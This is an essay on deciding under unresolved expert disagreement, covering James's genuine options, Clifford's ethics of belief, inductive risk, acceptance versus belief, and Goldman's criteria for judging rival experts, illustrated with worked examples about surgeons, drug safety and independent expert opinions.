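# Forced choices under expert disagreement: how to decide when the evidence is unresolved

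## What makes an option live, forced and momentous?

A forced choice under expert disagreement is a decision that someone has to make by a certain time, even though the evidence does not settle the question and experts give conflicting advice. Patients, courts and governments all face such choices. The subject belongs partly to epistemology, the theory of what people may reasonably believe, and partly to decision theory, the study of how they should act when unsure what will happen.

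An expert is someone whose training, experience or record gives other people reason to put weight on their opinion about a question. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. A forecaster who thinks rain more likely than not might have a credence of 0.7 in rain. The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning £50 has an expected value of £5. Utility is a measure of how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* gives the usual rule, which is to choose the act with the greatest expected utility whenever both the probabilities and the utilities are known. When experts disagree, often nobody can claim to know the probabilities. To suspend judgement about a claim is to take an attitude of neither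 belief nor disbelief towards it. A person who does this still has to work out what to do.

Much of the vocabulary for these choices comes from the American philosopher and psychologist William James. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), he defended the right to hold religious beliefs without conclusive evidence, but he opened with definitions that have proved useful well outside religion.

### James's definitions

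James uses *hypothesis* for anything that someone may propose for belief. He calls a hypothesis live if it strikes the person considering it as a real possibility, borrowing the term from electricians, who speak of live and dead wires. His example of a dead hypothesis is belief in the Mahdi, the redeemer whom many Muslims expect. James supposed that the idea had no credibility for his American college audience, but that an Arab, even one who did not follow the Mahdi, would consider it possible. Whether a hypothesis is live therefore depends on who is considering it. James measures liveness by the person's willingness to act, and he thinks that someone willing to act irrevocably on a hypothesis believes it for practical purposes.

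An *option* is a decision between two hypotheses, and it is a living option if both are live. "Be a theosophist or be a Mohammedan" was probably a dead option for James's listeners (theosophy was an occult religious movement of the time). "Be an agnostic or be a Christian" was a living one, because their upbringing gave each side some appeal.

An option is *forced* if there is no way to avoid choosing. James's example of an unforced option is the choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without it, which anyone can avoid by staying at home. "Either love me or hate me" is also unforced, since the listener can remain indifferent. But "either accept this truth or go without it" is forced, because there is no third possibility.

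For the *momentous* option James imagines himself as Fridtjof Nansen, the Norwegian explorer, inviting a listener to join his expedition to the North Pole. The listener will probably never get another such offer, and if he refuses he loses the prize as surely as if he had gone and failed. An option is trivial, by contrast, if it has any of these marks:

- the opportunity is not unique;
- the stake is small;
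- the chooser can reverse the decision if it turns out badly.

A chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and gets no clear result has lost some time, and James sees no vital harm in that.

An option that is living, forced and momentous at once is a *genuine* option.

In the third definition, James joins his marks of triviality with "or". Read strictly, this means that one mark is enough to make an option trivial, so a momentous option must be unique, important and irreversible. Henry Jackman reads it this way in *Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* (1999), but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only one of the three. Neither reading works well in practice. The looser one makes the last chance to buy a particular mug momentous, while the strict one makes a decision to drain a wetland permanently trivial as long as there are other wetlands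 to drain. A sensible middle course is to require high stakes and either a unique opportunity or an irreversible result.

### Forced with respect to what?

James says that every dilemma based on a complete logical disjunction is forced. This test is much too easy to pass, because almost any choice can be reworded as "A or not A", which is exhaustive. The umbrella choice was James's own example of an avoidable option, but it becomes forced if we describe it as "either go out with the umbrella or do not go out with it", because staying at home now falls under the second half. The rewording doesn't change the weather or what anyone can do about it.

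The same thing happens with beliefs. Molto (2025), in *Passional Atheism, Passional Agnosticism and 'The Will to Believe'*, points out that the choice between adopting a religious faith and going without it puts atheists and agnostics in the same group, since both go without. The choice between adopting atheism and going without it groups agnostics with theists instead. Each description reduces three attitudes to two options, and the agnostic's group depends on which description someone picks.

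A better test of whether an option is forced is whether abstaining leaves the chooser where one of the alternatives would have. Later in the lecture, James describes a man who hesitates indefinitely to ask a certain woman to marry him because he is not perfectly sure that she will prove an angel once he has brought her home. James says that by hesitating, the man cuts himself off from that possibility as decisively as if he had married somebody else.

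The comparison holds only for one good, marriage to this woman. It fails for other goods because a man who hesitates, unlike one who has married someone else, can still propose to another woman next year. James sees this and qualifies his claim when he applies the point to religion, calling it a forced option "so far as that good goes". By "that good" he means the benefit that religion promises to believers. Setting out his argument in full shows how much it depends on this qualification.

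| Attitude to the religious hypothesis | The promised good, if the hypothesis is true | False belief, if it is true | False belief, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe | Gained | No | Yes |
| Suspend judgement | Lost | No | No |
| Disbelieve | Lost | Yes | No |

In the column for the promised good, a person who suspends judgement does no better than one who disbelieves, and in that sense the option is forced. In the two columns for false belief, suspension differs from both belief and disbelief, and it is the only attitude that avoids error whatever the truth is. Whether the choice is forced therefore depends on which good is at stake. It is forced for someone who wants the promised good, but not for someone who cares only about avoiding error.

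Abstaining can also favour one of the alternatives. Jackman discusses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young Frenchman in the Second World War must either join the resistance or stay on the farm with his ageing mother. If he refuses to choose, he stays with his mother. In practical matters, one alternative is very often what happens by default, so not deciding has the same result as choosing it. The word "indefinitely" in the marriage example also matters, because a week's hesitation might do the suitor no harm and teach him something, though whether a particular delay is worthwhile is a separate question.

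### The thesis and its limits

James's thesis, stated in the fourth section of the lecture, is that "our passional nature not only lawfully may, but must, decide" a genuine option that by its nature cannot be decided on intellectual grounds. He was arguing against the mathematician W. K. Clifford's rule that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James's reason is that a person who says "leave the question open" has also made a passional decision, and runs the same risk of losing the truth as someone who says yes or no.

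Jackman argues that by "passional nature" James meant more than wishing, and included hopes, fears and the prejudices that people pick up from their upbringing and circumstances. He also separates two claims that the thesis conflates. "Must" is a claim that if the evidence does not decide and there is no way to abstain, something other than the evidence inevitably will, while "may" is a claim about what is legitimate. The first seems to me hard to deny once the option really is forced. The second needs more argument, since having to decide on something other than the evidence does not make every way of deciding equally good.

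James himself also limited the thesis to cases where the evidence does not favour one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this an explicit condition, that the option be "intellectually open", and requires only that the evidence be inadequate now. On this reading, if later evidence favours one side, the believer has to follow it. James's phrase about the nature of the case sounds stricter, but the looser reading is the one that matters for people with deadlines, because research could answer many of their questions, only too late to help.

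James also does not tell anyone which way to choose. Molto argues that he defends a right to believe and never a duty, and the text supports this, since James grants that "we may wait if we will", at our peril. In the marriage case, he rejects the policy of never proposing without certainty, but a man who thinks it over and decides against a particular proposal has done nothing wrong. Jackman's *Was William James an Evidentialist?* reports that James later thought "The Right to Believe" would have been a better title for his essay.

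James thought that science seldom produces genuine options. It makes no difference to most people, he says, whether they have a theory of Röntgen rays (X-rays, then a new discovery), so they do better to keep weighing the reasons on each side. He limits this advice to the "purely judging mind", and thinks that investigators benefit from an eager interest in one answer. In law courts, by contrast, a judge has to decide on the best evidence available at the time. James reports a learned judge's remark that few cases are worth much time, and that the important thing is to settle them on some acceptable principle.

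Whether an option is forced depends less on the subject matter than on who is asking. An engineer who studies cracks in dams can leave it open for years whether a certain pattern of cracking leads to collapse, but the same scientific question presents a forced option to the mayor of a village below a dam with that pattern, who can't leave it open.

### Whose possibilities count?

Of James's three conditions, liveness transfers least well from private life to public decisions because it varies from person to person. James attributes this variation to fear and hope, partisanship, and the pressure of "our caste and set". He recalls a leading biologist who told him that scientists ought to band together to suppress the evidence for telepathy even if it were true. Whatever one thinks of telepathy, this is a poor way to rule out a possibility.

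In the preface to *The Will to Believe, and Other Essays in Popular Philosophy* (1897), James narrows the doctrine to the individual's right to indulge a personal faith "at his personal risk", and he agrees that most of mankind lacks criticism and caution. An official who decides about flood defences, however, takes risks with other people's houses. If a severe flood does not feel possible to her, the residents have no reason to accept that as grounds for doing nothing. Public decisions need a standard for taking a possibility seriously that does not depend on the official's temperament. Where to set that standard is one of the main disputes about precaution.

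### Believing and doing

James's options are between hypotheses, or things to believe, while most of the choices that trouble patients and governments are between courses of action. His vocabulary still applies fairly well. A practical option is live if the chooser regards both courses as really possible, and forced if doing nothing amounts to taking one of them. But someone can be forced to act without being forced to believe. Jackman cites Bertrand Russell's example of a traveller at a fork in the road who does not know which path leads to his destination. He has to take one of them, but he need not believe that it is the right one. James, who held that action is the measure of belief, would have resisted so sharp a distinction. It is still worth keeping at the start, because showing that someone must act tonight does not show that they must also decide what to believe by then.

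### Two surgeons

All the tests apply to the following imaginary case. A woman arrives at a hospital in the evening with abdominal pain. One surgeon expects her appendix to rupture before morning and wants to operate tonight. Another, who has seen the same scan, expects the inflammation to subside and wants to wait.

The option is live if the patient regards both courses as real possibilities. It is dead if the patient would refuse surgery under any circumstances, and the surgeons' disagreement would then make no difference to what happened.

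Whether the option is forced depends, as before, on more than its wording. "Follow the first surgeon or follow the second" is forced with respect to preventing a rupture overnight, even though she could ask for a third opinion, because if she is still asking for opinions at dawn, she has had the second surgeon's treatment. It is not forced with respect to having a correct opinion about her appendix, since she can suspend judgement on that for as long as she likes. If a blood test due at ten o'clock would help, and the operation can safely wait until eleven, the choice is not forced until eleven.

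The option is also momentous because the stakes are high, the chance to operate before a rupture will not come back, and nobody can undo either an operation or a rupture. If the surgeons had disagreed about whether to remove a harmless mole this month or next, the option would have been trivial.

If the hospital had records of similar cases that both surgeons accepted as decisive, the patient could ask for them and the evidence would settle the question. The choice is harder when the first surgeon trusts the scan, the second trusts what he felt when he examined her, and neither accepts the other's standard.

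An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the rule of greatest expected value. Suppose an operation does the patient 10 units of harm whether or not she needed it, a rupture does 40, and operating tonight removes the danger completely. If *p* is the probability of a rupture, waiting has an expected harm of 40*p*, so operating is better when 40*p* is greater than 10, or when *p* is above 0.25.

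The first surgeon has a credence of 0.6 in a rupture, so she calculates an expected harm of 24 from waiting and 10 from operating. The second has a credence of 0.1, so he calculates an expected harm of only 4 from waiting. They agree on how harmful each outcome would be and apply the same rule correctly, but they give opposite advice. The patient has no credence of her own to use for *p*, so applying the rule more carefully won't give her an answer. Not every disagreement leads to opposite advice. If the second surgeon's credence were 0.3, the two would still disagree about the probability of a rupture, but both would tell her to have the operation.

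## Does a forced option license belief or only action?

The patient whose two surgeons disagree has to do something about her appendix before morning. Whether she may also believe one of them on inconclusive evidence is a separate question. Clifford, James's opponent, would have said she may not.

### The shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), Clifford describes a shipowner about to send an emigrant ship to sea. He knows that the ship is old and has often needed repairs, but an overhaul would be expensive. So he tells himself that it has survived many storms, that Providence will protect the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

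Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then changes the story so that the ship arrives safely, and he finds the owner just as guilty, because he judges him by how he came to his belief and not by whether it was true. His rule against believing on insufficient evidence applies to every person and every belief. If a man protests that he is too busy to study a question properly, Clifford answers that he should then have no time to believe.

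Clifford thinks the shipowner was wrong to believe in his ship, as well as to send her out. He accepts part of the objection that the belief did no harm by itself, since a man with a fixed conviction still chooses what to do, and the owner could have ordered an inspection however certain he felt. But Clifford thinks that someone who already holds a belief, or wants to hold it, can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He also thinks that a belief that leads to no action today will shape later beliefs, and that a person who believes carelessly becomes credulous and encourages other people to deceive him.

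Clifford's rule still allows people to act on evidence that doesn't justify belief. He says they often have a duty to act on probabilities in such cases, because acting and watching the results gives them evidence that may justify belief later.

### Two aims, and how to weigh them

James replies that we have two separable aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and that Clifford puts the second far above the first. Someone who believed nothing would avoid all errors but hold no true beliefs, while someone who believed whatever he heard would pick up many truths along with many falsehoods. James thinks Clifford's preference for avoiding error expresses a private horror of being duped. He compares this preference to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

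Some arithmetic, which is not in James, makes the reply more exact. Suppose that a true belief is worth *T*, a false one is worth −*F*, and suspending judgement is worth nothing either way. If someone's credence in a claim is *p*, believing it has an expected value of *pT* − (1 − *p*)*F*, which is positive when *p* is greater than *F*/(*T* + *F*). If truth and error matter equally, the threshold is one half. If an error is nine times as bad as a truth is good, it is 0.9. On this picture, Clifford gives *F* a very large value. Two people with the same credence who weigh truth and error differently can therefore disagree about whether to believe, although neither has misread the evidence.

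### When believing helps to make it true

In *William James on risk, efficacy, and evidentialism*, Magnus (2020) finds two independent arguments in James against Clifford's rule. The argument from efficacy applies to beliefs that help make themselves true. The argument from risk applies to any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, because such a conclusion may be wrong.

The best-known example of efficacy is James's alpine climber, who can get off a mountain only by a terrible leap. If he trusts himself, he will clear the gap. If he hesitates, he will fall. Magnus writes Pr(*S*) for the objective chance that the climber survives and Cr(*S*) for the climber's own credence that he will, and he sets the two equal:

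Pr(*S*) = Cr(*S*)

A climber with a credence of 1 that he will survive the jump survives, and one with a credence of 0 dies, so both predicted correctly. The evidence before the jump cannot settle which credence the climber should adopt, because any of them would turn out to be accurate. But he would rather live, and James regards that as reason enough to believe he will.

Scott Aikin and Robert Talisse, present-day philosophers who side with Clifford, answer that a reflective climber does have enough evidence. His evidence is that he believes he will make it and knows that such a belief helps him succeed. Magnus replies that the climber can't have formed the belief on this evidence, because the evidence doesn't exist until he has formed the belief.

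Magnus then changes the numbers. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that something like a gust of wind will ruin the jump, however confident the climber is:

Pr(*S*) = 0.9 × Cr(*S*)

A fully confident climber now has a 90% chance of surviving, so his credence is 0.1 too high. A climber with a credence of 0.5 has a 45% chance. Credence and chance are equal only at zero, so a climber who insists on an accurate credence must be certain that he will die, and he then has no chance of surviving. Magnus thinks it is better to believe and probably live, even though the credence is slightly inaccurate. The variant works against Aikin and Talisse because the confident climber can no longer claim that his credence fits the evidence, even after he has formed it.

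James finds the same pattern in cooperation. A few robbers can loot a train full of individually brave passengers because no passenger expects the others to back him up. If they all believed that everyone would rise together, everyone would. He finds it in courtship too, and speaks admiringly of men who win women's hearts by insisting that the women must love them. Aikin and Talisse say that this is how a stalker thinks. In a review of their *Pragmatism, Pluralism, and the Nature of Philosophy* (2018), Alexander Klein answers that the stalker is no counterexample, because his conviction does not produce affection and James's principle covers only beliefs that make themselves true. Klein is right, but his answer limits who can use the principle, because a person who thinks his confidence will help may be mistaken and needs ordinary evidence to find out.

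### The man who drank the bacteria

In the early 1980s, doctors attributed peptic ulcers to excess stomach acid. The Australian physician Barry Marshall and his collaborators had found a correlation between ulcers and a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, but the bacteria might have settled in stomachs that were already unhealthy. Almost all cats carry *Helicobacter*, yet ulcers are not common among them, and nothing happened when researchers infected piglets with *H. pylori*. Marshall then swallowed a vial of the bacteria. He fell ill, and his illness and biopsies together proved that the organism causes disease. Further research strengthened the link with ulcers, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize with his colleague Robin Warren.

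Marshall's confidence could get the experiment done, but it could not affect what causes ulcers. Magnus, who takes the example from Klein, concludes that Marshall believed his hypothesis before he had sufficient evidence for it and that he was entitled to. Marshall may instead have been no more convinced than his colleagues and only had more to gain, since his funding was running out and a successful infection could lead to a career in research. Magnus tests this by looking at how Marshall wanted to treat patients, where his own career was not at stake. Before he drank the bacteria, Marshall was willing to make recommendations based on his hypothesis, while his senior colleagues were unenthusiastic about doing so.

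This is good evidence that Marshall had a higher credence than they did. It is weaker evidence that he believed the hypothesis outright, since a doctor may reasonably prescribe a fairly safe drug against a cause he considers only likely. Magnus also argues that rules about belief should not condemn prize-winning science. Clifford has an answer in his second version of the shipowner story, where the ship's safe arrival does not excuse the owner. He could even claim that Marshall followed his view by acting on a probability to get the evidence he lacked.

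Still, the case shows why the argument from risk applies so widely. Marshall and his colleagues had the same inconclusive findings, and each could go wrong by accepting the hypothesis, rejecting it or waiting.

### Which values may count?

Magnus allows different values to count in the two arguments. When a belief helps to make itself true, any value may count, including the mere wish that it be true. Because the climber wants to survive, he may believe that he will.

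If the argument rests on risk alone, only conditional values may count. Marshall could consider what he would gain by believing his hypothesis if it was true and what he would lose if it was false, and likewise for disbelieving it. But he could not count it in the hypothesis's favour that the world, or his career, would go better if bacteria caused ulcers.

By this standard the shipowner did wrong, as Clifford concluded, even if Clifford's rule is too strict. He treated his wish that the ship were sound as evidence that it was, although believing so could not make it any safer. If he had considered what would happen if he called the ship sound and was wrong, he would have had to demand much better evidence.

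Most expert disputes resemble the ship more than the leap, because believing a claim does not help make it true. A surgeon's confidence does not make an appendix healthier, and a mayor's opinion does not affect whether a dam holds. The exceptions are mainly forecasts about what people will do. If many depositors believe a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Outside such cases, only the argument from risk applies, and the question becomes how much evidence is enough.

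### A threshold for calling something safe

Philosophers of science now call this the argument from inductive risk, meaning the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) is a classic statement of it. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work but never verify one completely, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would require much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

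The size of the difference depends on the loss from each error. Suppose an inspector must treat a drug as either safe or unsafe. A correct decision causes no loss, wrongly treating the drug as safe causes a loss of 99, and wrongly treating it as unsafe causes a loss of 1. Let *p* be the probability that the drug is safe.

| Decision | Cost if the drug is safe | Cost if it is unsafe | Expected cost |
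|---|---|---|---|
| Treat it as safe | 0 | 99 | 99(1 − *p*) |
| Treat it as unsafe | 1 | 0 | *p* |

Treating the drug as safe has the lower expected loss only when 99(1 − *p*) < *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 0.99. Even at *p* = 0.95, treating the drug as safe has an expected loss of 4.95, against 0.95 for treating it as unsafe.

In general, the threshold is the loss from a wrong "safe" divided by the sum of the losses from the two mistakes, so only their ratio matters. If the two mistakes about a batch of belt buckles were equally bad, a probability just above one half would be enough. For the patient with appendicitis, waiting when a rupture is coming is 30 units worse than operating, and operating unnecessarily is 10 units worse than waiting. She should therefore wait only if the probability of *no* rupture is above 30/40, or 0.75, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.25 for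 the probability of a rupture. A law that makes manufacturers prove their products safe also sets a high threshold, though usually without a number.

### Could scientists just report the probability?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) accepts that choosing a threshold for accepting a hypothesis requires value judgements, but he concludes that scientists should not choose one. He argues that they should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave the decisions to others.

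His main reason is that the consequences of accepting a hypothesis depend on how people use it. The claim that a batch of polio vaccine is free from active virus, for example, doesn't specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and a probability that is high enough for the monkeys might be too low for the children. The difficulty is greater for a scientific law, because people may use it in countless decisions where an error would have quite different consequences, and a scientist who simply "accepts" the law can't have weighed them all.

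Rudner anticipated this proposal and replied that a scientist who reports a probability of *p* thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, and so makes a value judgement. But a person can have a credence of 0.7 in rain without having considered, let alone accepted, any hypothesis about the number 0.7. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise on policy, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. A scientist's private confidence may involve no choice, but telling a minister "0.95" is an act, and she can do it too early or with too little care.

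Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a more damaging answer to Jeffrey by arguing that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. They choose methods, decide how to classify unclear data and rely on background assumptions. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, for instance, some animals will develop cancer without exposure. If the researchers set a strict standard of statistical significance, they will attribute extra cancers to the chemical only when the difference between the dosed and undosed groups is large. They will then raise fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but miss more harmful ones. A lax standard has the opposite effect. They can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one with more animals.

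A regulator who receives only the final result may never learn of these choices, and so may be unable to correct for them. Douglas adds that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share the ordinary moral duty to consider the foreseeable results of being wrong. In her view, values can help decide how much evidence to demand, which is an *indirect* role, but they cannot serve as evidence. A scientist who concluded that a chemical was harmless because its makers were good people would be giving values a *direct* role in judging evidence, which Douglas rules out.

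Jeffrey's advice is still good wherever scientists can follow it, because people with different thresholds can use a probability but not a bare "safe". Reporting probabilities can also show that some experts disagree less than they seem to. If one expert calls a drug safe and another refuses to, both may put the probability of safety at 0.97 and differ only about how bad a mistake would be. The two surgeons, however, disagree about the probability itself. Douglas is also right that giving a number doesn't remove value judgements, so scientists should disclose which kind of error they tried harder to avoid.

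### Bad habits and dogmatism

Aikin and Talisse doubt that people can safely make even limited exceptions to Clifford's rule. They compare someone who believes without enough evidence "just this once" to a dieter or a smoker who gives in once. The exception weakens the habit of resisting, so the person later believes carelessly where it matters. They also think James's view encourages dogmatism. A person who believes wholeheartedly because success requires it will come to regard doubt as a kind of betrayal.

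Magnus admits that he sometimes eats a whole packet of sweets after meaning to eat two, but he doesn't conclude that nobody should ever open a packet. He also argues that strict abstinence is impossible, since every inference from experience goes beyond the evidence. He adds that Marshall's colleagues did not become credulous by tolerating him, since they let him hold his hypothesis without letting it guide the treatment of patients. To the charge of dogmatism, Magnus replies that James thinks any belief may need correction. People should keep inquiring after they come to believe something, and the climber no longer needs his certainty once he has landed.

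Neither side offers measurements of whether people who make one exception go on to make others. But the reply from Marshall's case depends on other people being able to stop him from acting, and the shipowner had no senior colleagues to keep his ship in port. James's openness to correction is also a weaker safeguard than Magnus suggests, because James says that the greatest empiricists, left to their instincts, "dogmatize like infallible popes". A better safeguard is the balance he describes in the most useful investigator, who is eagerly interested in one side of a question but equally nervous about being deceived, though Clifford would reply that few people keep that balance for long.

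### Accepting without believing

Marshall's hospital controlled what he could do but left him free to believe what he liked. One person might be able to separate belief from action in a similar way. The philosopher L. J. Cohen distinguished believing a claim from accepting it. Here, believing a claim means taking it to be true. Accepting it means using it as a premise for deciding what to do, whether or not one thinks it true.

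A person's belief about a claim doesn't by itself settle whether she should act as if it were true. The drug inspector thinks the drug is very probably safe, with a credence of 0.95, yet she ought to treat it as unsafe. In Jeffrey's vaccine example, the same person may treat one batch as free of virus for monkeys and as possibly contaminated for children, without changing her opinion of the vaccine.

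Acceptance also suits people with deadlines because they can choose it. James concedes that nobody can decide to believe that Abraham Lincoln is a myth, or that the two one-dollar bills in his pocket make a hundred dollars. He thinks the will has more influence over live hypotheses, but even then people can seldom make themselves believe something by a deadline. If the patient must decide by nine o'clock, she can agree to an operation whatever she believes at that point.

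James, who measures belief by action, would see little difference between believing a claim and acting on it. In a note to his lecture, he infers that forbidding people to believe in religion also forbids them to act as if it were true. Clifford would partly agree, since he denies that anything is a belief if it has no influence on action. If someone acted on a claim in every situation, at any stakes, it would be hard to say what more belief could add, but people who merely accept a claim do not act this way. The patient who has the operation may still ask the surgeon afterwards whether her appendix was really about to rupture, and she might refuse to bet her house that it was.

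Clifford's worry about fair inquiry also applies to acceptance. An official who has treated a dam as sound for ten years may struggle to judge a new crack fairly, even if she had doubts at the start. A written record of why she accepted the claim and what would make her drop it gives some protection against this.

The climber is a harder test. If only real belief will steady his feet, acceptance is no substitute, and James keeps his exception. But James assumes this. Many people commit fully to a jump or a penalty kick that they would rate at fifty-fifty, and they do it by not thinking about the odds. If resolve is enough, the climber can commit to the leap without believing that he will survive it. Jeffrey similarly takes faith, in Pascal's wager and in Socrates' confidence that inquiry is worthwhile, to mean commitment to a course of action that would be useless or even harmful if the thesis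 were false. In his example, knowledge is so valuable that it is rational to inquire even if the probability of finding any is only 0.001. Someone who inquires at those odds does not believe that he will succeed.

If this view of acceptance is right, James's thesis is most defensible as a claim about action. When an option is forced and the evidence doesn't settle it, we have to decide on some other basis, and we can legitimately consider how bad each possible mistake would be. A right to believe remains in the cases, perhaps rare, where belief itself produces the result and resolve would not. We may also have some freedom in how high a credence must be to count as belief, since Magnus is right that evidence alone doesn't determine how to balance gaining truth against avoiding error. But a decision-maker loses little by not using that freedom. Klein argues in *Science, Religion, and "The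 Will to Believe"* that James never meant to loosen the standards for belief and was influenced by the idea that hypotheses have a crucial role in discovery. If so, James might have minded this result less than his lecture suggests.

The patient can therefore accept "it will rupture tonight" as the premise for an operation while suspending judgement about whether it will. But she still has no agreed way to choose between the probabilities her surgeons give.

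## Whom should one trust when experts share no criteria?

The patient can't examine her own appendix, so she has to judge her surgeons. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether someone in her position can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts more than the other without first becoming an expert. His novice has no opinions about the subject, or none that she trusts, and no time to train before the deadline. She therefore can't check the experts' answers against her own, as scientists can when they assess a colleague.

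A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses has a similar problem. He did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman discusses five possible checks of this kind on intellectual experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals by third parties, interests and biases, and track records.

### Checking the expert instead of the claim

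A novice can seldom test an expert's argument directly, because she doesn't know whether the technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers all of her opponent's objections, and her opponent answers none of hers, the novice may infer that the first expert knows the subject better. She can't draw this inference from a short newspaper account of the dispute. The inference is also unreliable when one side has merely practised more, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. In a long-running dispute, both sides may have a fluent reply to everything.

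Credentials are most useful for ruling out impostors. Degrees and accreditation show that established authorities once judged the holder to have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. They seldom help anyone choose between two surgeons at the same hospital, and because certifiers test whether candidates agree with them, a certificate can't settle a dispute about whether the certifiers' own methods are sound. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their many credentials. A doctorate also can't rule out that its holder is an expert only in what Goldman calls the weak sense, someone who knows all the evidence and the literature but is largely wrong about the main questions.

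An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman reports a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Companies may choose to study their more promising drugs, which could explain some of the gap, but it is large enough to justify asking who paid for a study. This check fails when both experts have something to gain. It also fails when a whole field shares a bias, for example because its members all exaggerate their results to attract funding, and that failure is harder to notice.

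Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, an expert with no financial interest may still judge badly. But experts in some fields still do better than novices, as astronomers do in predicting eclipses.

Goldman also uses eclipses to show how a novice can judge an expert by track record, which he thinks may be her best evidence. She can check answers she couldn't have worked out herself, because a question that is too difficult for her at one time can be easy later. Only someone with special knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain date in 2130, but on that date anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. She can likewise watch a mechanic make a broken engine run. Luck is an unlikely explanation for success when there are thousands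 of possible answers, as when a doctor picks one medicine out of all those available. Once she has verified a few experts this way, she also has some reason to trust the people they train or recommend.

Often, however, she can't get the records. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often an expert witness has been right. For some questions no record exists, because the answer will come decades later or the event would be the first of its kind, as a catastrophe caused by advanced AI would be. Even when records exist, rival experts can disagree about what counted as a success.

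### Counting independent opinions

When the novice can't rank two experts, she may want to ask some more and side with the majority. Goldman shows with a short piece of probability theory when this helps. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, and suppose that experts *X* and *Y* both assert it. The ratio of the probability of their both asserting *H* if it is true to the probability of their both asserting it if it is false equals

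[P(*X* asserts *H* | *H*) / P(*X* asserts *H* | not-*H*)] × [P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* does, and *H*) / P(*Y* asserts *H* | *X* does, and not-*H*)]

The first bracket gives the weight of *X*'s opinion, and the second gives what *Y* adds to it. If *Y* repeats whatever *X* says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so *Y* adds nothing. *Y* also adds nothing if he follows *X* only 80% of the time, provided he does so equally often whether *X* is right or wrong. *Y*'s agreement adds weight only if it is more likely when *X* is right.

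Whether experts reached their opinions independently can greatly change the odds. Suppose a novice initially considers two possible answers equally likely, and each expert is right 70% of the time. One expert's opinion then multiplies the odds of the answer it favours by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. If three independent experts disagree with a fourth, the fourth cancels one of the three, which leaves odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favour of the majority. If two of the three only repeat the third, there are just two independent opinions, one on each side, and the odds are even. In the middle row below, two of the three partly follow the third, each agreeing with that expert 90% of the time when the expert is right and 60% when the expert is wrong.

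| How the three came to agree | Odds in favour of the majority | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 5.4 to 1 | 84% |
| Two partly followed the other | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| Two repeated the other | 1 to 1 | 50% |

A smaller group can also outweigh a larger one. Two independent experts who are each right 80% of the time give odds of 16 to 1 for the view they share, while five independent experts who are each right 60% of the time give odds of 7.6 to 1 for theirs.

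Experts who read each other's work can still be independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. If *Y* studies *X*'s reasons, looks for flaws and would have dissented on finding one, his agreement adds weight to *X*'s view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may presume independence unless they have evidence against it. Goldman rejects this because experts in the same field so often learn from the same teachers and leading figures. His caution seems right, and a novice can apply it by asking how each additional expert reached their opinion.

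### What the experts may fail to share

Goldman's checks work best when the disagreeing experts share criteria, meaning standards of evidence, method or track record that they all accept for judging which of them is right. For example, two hydrologists who disagree about how high a river will rise tomorrow can settle the question by reading a gauge they both trust.

Other experts accept the same criteria but weigh them differently. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn names five characteristics of a good scientific theory, which he regards as scientists' shared basis for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness (the capacity to lead to new findings). But a theory can do well on one and badly on another, so scientists who accept all five can reasonably make different choices. Kuhn offers no formula for weighing the five,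 but some invented scores show how the disagreement can arise. Suppose the hydrologists are choosing between two models of flooding and agree on each model's scores out of ten.

| Model | Accuracy | Simplicity | Total if accuracy counts for 70% | Total if accuracy counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

A hydrologist who cares mostly about accuracy prefers A, while one who distrusts complicated models prefers B. New data may not make them agree, though a surprising enough result could. If later floods reduced B's accuracy score to 2, its total for the second hydrologist would fall to 5.6, and she would switch to A.

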